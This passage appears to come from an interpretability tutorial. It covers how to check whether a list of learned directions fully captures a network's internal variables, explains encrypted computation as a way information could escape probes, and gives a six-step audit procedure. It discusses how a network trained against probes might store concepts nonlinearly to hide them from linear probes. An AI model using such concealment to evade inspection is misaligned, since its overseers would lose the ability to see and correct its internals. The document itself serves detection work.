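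Homomorphic encryption is the extreme case of a system that relies on variables no practical probe could find. As a simpler example, suppose a system has to add 3 and 4, but first disguises each number by adding a secret random digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. If the secret digits are 8 and 5, the system stores 1 and 9. It adds these and again keeps only the last digit, which gives 0. Anyone who knows the secret digits can subtract 8 and 5 from 0, ignoring multiples of ten, and get 7.

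If the system picks new secret digits every time, the stored numbers are completely random to anyone who doesn't know those digits. No probe trained on the stored numbers alone could beat chance, however many examples it had, even though the system would still add correctly.

Homomorphic encryption extends this idea to any calculation made up of additions and multiplications. Decrypting each stored result gives exactly what the unencrypted calculation would have produced at that step.

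At least one of the tests above would still work on such a system. Probes and PCA would find nothing meaningful, but if the analyst kept only what these methods had found and removed the rest, the model would stop working. The analyst would then know that something was missing, but not what it was.

Trained networks are unlikely to work like this. Encrypted computation is slow, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this hints at one of the practical pressures that push learning systems towards simpler formats. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for hiding its intermediate steps. And a network that produces readable answers would have to decrypt them at some point, so its weights or activations would have to contain the key.

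Lampinen and colleagues also note that separately trained systems often develop similar representations, which one wouldn't expect if each used its own code. But they point out that the similarity may be mainly in the easiest features, so it is weak evidence about the rest.

The argument is weaker for networks that developers train against probes. *LEACE* raises the possibility of erasing a concept throughout training, and says it is not yet known whether the network would respond by storing the concept in a purely nonlinear form. That would be much easier than encrypting the concept, and it would be enough to hide it from a linear probe.

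### A combined procedure

An analyst who has a list of directions and wants to know whether it is complete could proceed as follows:

1. Collect inputs from several sources, including some that differ deliberately from the usual ones, and set part of them aside. Run PCA and clustering on the rest before choosing any labels, and investigate large components that nobody can name.
2. Keep only the listed directions and replace everything else with its average. Compare the outputs with the original model's, separately for each type of input. Any group with poor agreement probably depends on something that isn't on the list.
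3. Restore the model, then delete the listed directions instead. Compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. If the model still does much better than a simple baseline, look for what it is using.
4. For each named variable, train linear and nonlinear probes on what remains, and test them on the inputs set aside in step 1. Test within groups that share other important variables as well as overall.
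5. Move each listed direction within its natural range, alone and in combination with others. Note which outputs none of them affects.
6. Ask a colleague to plant several variables of different strengths in a copy of the model, and repeat the search without knowing what they are. Record which ones the search misses, and treat unplanted variables of similar strength as ones it could also have missed.
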